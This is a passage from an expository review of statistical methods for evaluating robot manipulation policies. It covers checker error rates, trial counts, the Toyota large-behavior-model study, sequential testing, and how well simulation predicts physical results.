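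The greater danger is that the perturbation changes the checker's error rates. Suppose a height threshold works for a bowl but rejects many correct placements of a taller bottle, so a falls from 0.90 to 0.60. A policy that truly succeeds 80% of the time with both objects would then appear to drop from 73% to 49%, even though only the checker failed to generalise.

Designers should therefore validate the checker on the unperturbed task first. The checker should accept correct executions that reach the goal by different routes, and reject a robot that does nothing, moves the wrong object or drops the right one outside the target. A person should then label a random sample of real rollouts without seeing the checker's results. The sample should include enough successes and failures to estimate a and b separately. Even if the checker accepts all 50 rollouts that the person judged successful,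 the 95% interval for a extends down to 93%.

Each kind of perturbation that could affect the verdict needs the same checks. A new wall colour shouldn't affect a test based on object positions, but a new object, container or goal can. Replaying a correct execution in the perturbed scene is a quick first test, because if the checker rejects it, a low score there isn't evidence of a weak policy.

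## Physical robots: how many trials, which objects, and whether simulation predicts the result

A thousand extra rollouts in simulation take only computing time, but on a physical robot someone has to put the objects back after every attempt. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) say in *Beyond Binary Success* that manipulation policies often get only 10 to 60 physical trials. Many papers don't give the number. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) surveyed 113 methods for controlling multi-fingered hands and found the trial counts behind the success rates for only 70 of them.

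A success rate is hard to interpret without the number of trials. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) had two robot arms flip a pancake and serve it. Policy A succeeded in 15 of 18 trials (83%) and policy B in 11 of 17 (65%). Assuming beforehand that every success rate was equally plausible, they calculated from these results a probability of 0.11 that B is the better policy. With nearly the same percentages, that probability would be about 0.28 if the counts were 5 of 6 and 6 of 9, and almost zero if they were 150 of 180 and 110 of 170.

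### The Toyota evaluation

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) reports one of the largest physical comparisons of robot policies, run by the Toyota Research Institute (TRI). The team tested whether training on many tasks helps a policy with any one of them. It trained a large behavior model (LBM), a policy that learns from demonstrations of many tasks, on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. These came from more than 500 tasks that the team recorded itself and from public datasets. The team then fine-tuned the LBM on each test task and compared it with a policy trained from scratch on that task alone. The study includes 1,800 physical rollouts and more than 47,000 simulated ones.

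Each policy got 50 physical rollouts per task and condition, or about 200 in simulation. The physical trials ran in random order to keep slow changes in the lab from favouring one policy. The operators didn't know which policy was controlling the robot, so their expectations couldn't favour one either. For the longer tasks, they also filled in a list of milestones, so readers can tell a robot that nearly finished from one that never moved.

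For each success rate, the team calculated a range of plausible true values, as in the pancake example. A policy that succeeds in 25 of 50 rollouts has a 95% range of roughly 37% to 63%. The team then used statistical tests to compare the policies on each task, correcting for the number of comparisons. They also released the outcomes of individual rollouts in *Data from: A careful examination of large behavior models for multitask dexterous manipulation* (2026), so anyone can repeat the analysis.

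The shifted conditions changed things such as object positions and lighting. The table gives the number of tasks from the LBM's original training data on which the fine-tuned LBM was significantly better than the single-task policy.

| | Normal conditions | Shifted conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 3 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Physical robot | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

The fine-tuned LBM was also significantly better than the single-task policies when the team pooled the tasks, both in simulation and on the robot, with and without the shift. Without fine-tuning, the LBM did about as well as they did in simulation and somewhat worse on the robot. That comparison is less certain, because the team later found an error in how it had scaled the LBM's training data.

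The team concludes that training on many tasks makes policies more robust. The simulated results support this, since the overall gap between the two policies also widened under the shift. The physical results show that the fine-tuned LBM is better in shifted conditions, but they don't show that its lead grows there. Counting significant differences is also a crude way to measure robustness, because if both policies score near 100% in normal conditions, a real difference between them may become visible only when the task gets harder.

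Even 50 rollouts can detect only large differences. When success rates are near 50%, a comparison with 50 rollouts per policy has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 28 percentage points. With 200 rollouts per policy, it has the same chance of detecting a gap of about 14 points. Many published improvements are smaller than that. Snyder and colleagues, two of whom work at TRI, warn that without a rigorous test, researchers may report statistical noise as progress. The Toyota ranges also leave out variation between training runs.

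One simulated task shows why it helps to watch the rollouts. When the fine-tuned LBM had to turn a cup upside down in normal conditions, it succeeded only 33.5% of the time. In 89 of 200 rollouts, the robot stayed in its starting pose until time ran out, which it didn't do in shifted conditions. This failure lowered the score in normal conditions, so a drop calculated from 33.5% would make the policy look more robust to the shift than it is.

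### Nine objects are nine observations

Suppose a policy tries to pick up nine unfamiliar objects, 50 times each, and succeeds in 270 of the 450 rollouts, or 60%. Treating the rollouts as independent gives a margin of error of 4.5 points. But suppose the successes per object were 46, 44, 41, 36, 31, 27, 21, 15 and 9. The success rate then ranges from 92% on the easiest object to 18% on the hardest, so the average depends heavily on which nine objects the researchers chose.

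To make a claim about unfamiliar objects in general, the analysis should treat the nine success rates as nine measurements. Their standard deviation is 26 points, so the standard error is 26/√9, or 8.7 points. With so few measurements, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.31 instead of 1.96. The result is 60% ± 20 points, and this margin is more than four times the original one.

Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, give a formula for planning such tests. They apply it to random arrangements of a shelf, but it works equally well for objects. With K objects and J rollouts of each, the variance of the average is

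(σ² + B/J) / K

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true success rates across objects, and B is the average chance variance within an object, p(1 − p). More rollouts per object shrink only B/J, so the variance cannot fall below σ²/K however often the robot repeats the same nine objects. The table applies the formula to objects that differ as much as those in the example.

| Test | Rollouts | Margin of error |
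|---|---|---|
| 9 objects of equal difficulty, 50 rollouts each | 450 | ± 5 points |
| 9 objects of varied difficulty, 50 rollouts each | 450 | ± 20 points |
| 9 objects of varied difficulty, 500 rollouts each | 4,500 | ± 20 points |
| 90 objects of varied difficulty, 5 rollouts each | 450 | ± 7 points |

Running ten times as many rollouts on the same nine objects barely reduces the margin of error, while spreading the original 450 rollouts over 90 objects cuts it by two thirds. This assumes that the objects are a random sample of those the robot may encounter. If the robot will only ever handle these nine, the margin is about 4 percentage points, and more rollouts do reduce it.

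The pick-and-place study that compared RL with SFT tested both policies on the same nine held-out objects, so an object that is hard for both lowers both scores and affects the gap less. But the gap may differ between objects. If each policy were equally likely to do better on any given object, the chance of RL doing better on at least eight of the nine would be 2%, and on at least seven, 9%. Liu and colleagues' totals don't show how many objects RL did better on.

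The same reasoning applies to starting positions. Kress-Gazit and colleagues ran two shirt-folding policies, A and B, five times each from each of five starting arrangements of the shirt. A succeeded in 72% of trials and B in 80%. Both always succeeded from three of the arrangements, so the difference comes entirely from the other two, where A succeeded in 3 of 10 trials and B in 5 of 10. If the researchers had started one policy mostly from easy arrangements and the other mostly from hard ones, they could have found a large gap in favor of either policy.

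Toyota's pooled physical results also come from only a handful of tasks. Hundreds of rollouts make them quite precise for those tasks, but not for manipulation tasks in general.

### Stopping a comparison early

If one policy is clearly better after 15 trials, running another 35 wastes the operator's time. But running an ordinary test after each batch and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false positives. With two equally good policies and five equal batches, testing at the 5% level would wrongly find a difference about 14% of the time, because each test is another chance of a false positive.

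Sequential tests allow for repeated looks. Snyder and colleagues developed one called N-SCORE, which keeps a running measure of evidence, X, that the new policy is better than the old one. X starts at 1. After each pair of rollouts, one per policy, it becomes

X × (1 + ξ × (new score − old score))

The scores and the weight ξ lie between 0 and 1, and the program sets ξ from earlier pairs only. At the 5% level, evaluators stop the test and conclude that the new policy is better when X reaches 20, which is 1/0.05.

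For example, if ξ stays at 0.5 and each trial is scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, X grows by half when only the new policy succeeds, halves when only the old one does, and otherwise stays the same. Eight wins without a loss bring X to 25.6 and end the test. With one loss, the new policy needs ten wins.

If the new policy is no better, X isn't expected to grow, whatever the weights. By Ville's inequality, a quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and isn't expected to grow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This bound covers the whole sequence of trials, so the evaluator can check X after every pair.

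This guarantee limits how often a policy that is no better passes the test. Snyder and colleagues instead state in their theorem that a new policy that passes has at most a 5% chance of being no better, which doesn't follow from the guarantee. Suppose only 10 of 100 new policies are better and the test detects 8 of them. It may also pass 5% of the other 90, or between four and five policies, so more than a third of the announced improvements would be false.

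Snyder and colleagues replayed Toyota's physical trials on five long tasks, most of them household jobs. The table shows how many of the 50 available rollouts per policy N-SCORE needed to find the fine-tuned LBM better than the single-task policy.

| Task | Success or failure only | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Set up breakfast | 19 | 12 |
| Clear a counter | 25 | 16 |
| Cut an apple | no decision | 29 |
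| Clean up litter | no decision | 36 |
| Install a bike rotor | no decision | no decision |

Across both policies, the original evaluation used 500 rollouts. N-SCORE would have needed 388 if each rollout were scored only as success or failure, and 286 with partial credit, so partial credit accounts for just under half of the total saving. Two other methods needed fewer rollouts than N-SCORE on the same data. A test designed for success-or-failure scores needed 376, and an older general method needed 260 with partial credit.

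Partial credit also changes what the test measures. For the apple task, the faster decision shows that the fine-tuned LBM gets further on average, but not that it finishes the task more often, which is what a user cares about.

Early stopping also usually overstates the true gap, because a test tends to stop when the observed gap happens to be unusually wide. Measuring how far success falls when the camera moves, and not just whether it falls, therefore takes more trials. The trials also have to be in random order, because if the operator goes through the objects one at a time, the test may stop after the first two.

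N-SCORE also requires independent trials under stable conditions, but conditions in a lab can change without anyone noticing. Kress-Gazit and colleagues' shirt-folding policy A succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from four starting arrangements. When they retested it from the same arrangements after reorganising their lab, it failed all eight times. Half of these failures began from arrangements where it had never failed before. They caught the problem only because they had recorded the arrangements and could recreate them.

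### Whether simulation predicts physical results

Simulation could replace many physical trials if its results predicted physical ones. SIMPLER (2024), the source of the SimplerEnv benchmark in the 2026 audit, was an influential attempt to show this for policies trained on physical-robot data. It adjusted the simulated arm to respond like the real one and edited the simulated images to resemble real camera views, then ran the same policies in both settings and compared the scores.

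They used two measures of agreement. The first was the ordinary correlation between simulated and physical success rates. The second, called mean maximum rank violation, penalises a simulator for putting policies in the wrong order. If Rᵢ is the physical success rate of policy i, then

MMRV = average over policies i of the largest |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| among policies j that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of i

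Suppose three policies succeed 70%, 65% and 20% of the time on the robot, and 40%, 50% and 5% in simulation. The simulator swaps the top two, whose real success rates are 5 points apart, and ranks the other pairs correctly. The MMRV is (5 + 5 + 0)/3, or 3.3 points. This is a good result even though every simulated rate is at least 15 points too low, because MMRV doesn't measure the gap between simulated and real success rates. It is therefore useful for choosing between policies, but not for estimating how often the robot will fail.

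Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, report that SIMPLER's rankings of VLAs matched those from physical tests. They also cite later studies in which simulation correlated well with physical performance across policies, or across conditions for one policy. They don't think this is enough to infer a physical success rate from simulation alone. Agreement can also disappear when developers start training for the benchmark. For example, the audit's policies were trained on simulated demonstrations from beside the test positions, so SIMPLER's original comparison can't show how they would perform on a physical robot.

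In the Toyota results, every policy did better on the physical robot than in simulation on two tasks. For turning a mug the right way up, the time limit is a likely reason. Simulated rollouts stopped at a fixed time, while in physical rollouts the operator could let the robot finish. When the team cut off the physical rollouts at the same time, success fell to a similarly low rate. The team hasn't found the cause for the other task, moving a kiwi to the centre of the table. A gap between simulation and reality can therefore come from the test rules as well as from the images or physics.

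In *LLM4Robot-Bench*, Yu, Meng and colleagues (2026) compared simulated and physical trials more directly. They built simulated copies of 16 physical household tasks, measuring the table, weighing objects and adjusting friction to match. GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that also generated CaPtain's training examples, controlled two robot arms without training on the tasks. It attempted each task three times in each setting and succeeded in 20 of 48 simulated trials and 22 of 48 physical ones.

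Ten of the 16 tasks had the same number of successes in both settings, and the other six differed by one. The correlation across tasks is about 0.91. But in all ten exact matches, GPT-6 Astra either succeeded every time (three tasks, such as placing a marker) or never succeeded (seven tasks, such as unscrewing a bottle cap). As with the first Colosseum benchmark, much of the correlation reflects differences in difficulty between tasks. Three trials are also too few to establish close agreement, since the 95% Wilson interval for three successes out of three is 44% to 100%.

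The judging methods also differed between the two settings. For aligning a charger with a socket, a person judged the physical result by eye, while the simulator applied a fixed tolerance. In the one simulated failure, the model kept correcting the alignment until it ran out of allowed steps. Yu and colleagues call their comparison descriptive and specific to GPT-6 Astra. With only one model, they couldn't test whether simulation ranks policies correctly.

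Neither study shows whether simulation predicts the effect of a perturbation. Yu and colleagues varied only how the objects lay, and the Toyota team says its simulated and physical shifts aren't directly comparable because it created them differently. The best evidence among these cases is still the small hardware check of COLOSSEUM V2, where simulation predicted relative drops in performance fairly well. There is no comparable check for VLAs given new instructions.

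### Correcting many simulated trials with a few physical ones

A simulator can be useful even if it is biased, provided that researchers measure the bias. Badithela and colleagues do this with a method called SureSim. They run a small number of trials both physically and in simulation, with the same objects and starting positions, and add many more trials in simulation alone. In its simplest form, the estimate is

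physical success ≈ average of the extra simulations + average of (physical − simulated) over the pairs

Suppose the robot succeeds in 22 of 40 physical trials (55%), and its simulated copy succeeds in 26 of the same 40 (65%). The simulated success rate is 10 percentage points too high. If the policy then succeeds in 62% of 1,000 further simulations, subtracting those 10 points gives a corrected estimate of 52%.

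The benefit depends on how often the simulated and physical outcomes match in individual trials, because errors that vary from trial to trial widen the margin of error, while a constant bias does not. If the outcomes differ in 6 of the 40 pairs, the margin is about 12 points, compared with 15 for the physical trials alone. Reaching 12 points with only physical trials would take about 66 trials. If the outcomes differ in 14 pairs but the average bias is still 10 points, the margin grows to 18, which is worse than using the physical trials alone.

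This requirement differs from SIMPLER's because a simulator can rank policies perfectly and still be poor at predicting whether a particular grasp will succeed, in which case it hardly reduces the number of physical trials. Badithela and colleagues tested a diffusion policy and a fine-tuned version of π0 with varied objects and starting positions, and needed 20–25% fewer physical trials. They also describe a case where the mismatch was too large for simulation to help. A more cautious version of the method combines its interval with one from the physical trials alone, which limits the loss if the simulator is poor.

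The example uses the simple formula for margins of error, whereas SureSim uses intervals that remain valid with few trials. They are valid only if all configurations come from the same distribution and the physical ones are chosen from it at random. Researchers who run physical trials only on the easiest configurations will measure the simulator's bias on those configurations, which may differ from its bias overall. Similarly, pairs collected under normal lighting can't correct simulations with dim lighting, because the simulator may handle shadows badly. Measuring a drop in success therefore requires physical pairs in both conditions, so simulation saves fewer physical trials.

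### Choosing the physical scenes

The physical tests in the earlier cases mostly used controlled perturbation, which makes it clear what caused a drop in success. But such a test usually covers one lab and a few objects, and the designer decides which changes to try and how large they are.

RoboArena, which Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives up this control in exchange for variety. Evaluators at several institutions use the same type of robot but choose their own tasks and scenes. In each scene, they run two policies without knowing which is which, and score both. Blinding guards against favouritism, and because both policies run in the same scene, its difficulty affects them about equally. The new scenes also provide many different situations with a few rollouts in each, which the nine-object test lacks.

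Snyder and colleagues applied N-SCORE to RoboArena scores for four policies. To keep the overall risk of finding a false difference at 5%, they divided that risk among the six pairwise comparisons. N-SCORE separated all four policies after 1,419 rollouts and ranked π0-FAST first. The older general method couldn't separate π0 from PG-Diff even after 1,881 rollouts.

RoboArena can show which policy does better across the scenes its evaluators thought of. It can't measure how much a policy's performance drops under unfamiliar conditions, because a scene has no unperturbed version to compare with. It also doesn't show why a policy failed, since the light, the objects and the instruction may all differ from those in the training data. The results also depend on who takes part. If most evaluators like to test cups and bowls, the ranking mainly reflects how well the policies handle cups and bowls.

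Gläßer and colleagues propose a benchmark that standardises the distribution of scenes instead of the scenes themselves. A program draws a random arrangement of doors, drawers and empty compartments for KALLAX, a widely sold IKEA shelf, and any lab can rebuild that arrangement from a code number. Developers know what kinds of shelf to expect but not which ones they will face, so they can't tune a robot to the test. Labs can also compare different kinds of robot, which RoboArena doesn't allow.

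Gläßer and colleagues tested two mobile robots, Spot and Stretch, in labs in different countries. Spot opened 88% of drawers across six shelf arrangements, and Stretch opened 64% across eight. If the 376 drawer trials were treated as independent, this 24-point gap would have a margin of error of about 9 points. The researchers instead compared averages for each arrangement, which gave an interval of 4 to 45 points. With only a few arrangements, the ranking can even reverse when the robots are tested on different ones. Spot scored 65% on one subset and Stretch 71% on another, although Spot led 93% to 58% on the arrangements they shared.

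Testing both robots on some of the same arrangements reduces this uncertainty. By their formula, sharing half of the arrangements cuts the smallest reliably detectable gap for drawers from 23 points to 18. This assumes that a difficult arrangement is equally difficult for both robots. A low drawer might be awkward for Stretch and easy for Spot, and such differences don't cancel out, so the true reduction may be smaller. Sharing arrangements also gives developers more opportunity to prepare for known scenes.

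The proposal gives up some realism, because a shelf is a small part of a home and the designers still decide how common drawers are. Spot and Stretch have different bodies, cameras and software, so comparing them can't show which of these caused a difference in their results. One researcher rebuilt the shared arrangements in both labs, so nobody yet knows how much results vary when separate teams rebuild the same shelf.

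A lab could combine random scenes with controlled perturbation. For example, it could draw 40 shelf arrangements at random and run the same policy on each one twice, once with the camera in its usual place and once with it moved. Comparing the two runs on each arrangement would isolate the effect of moving the camera, and comparing results across all 40 would show how far that effect holds beyond a single scene.
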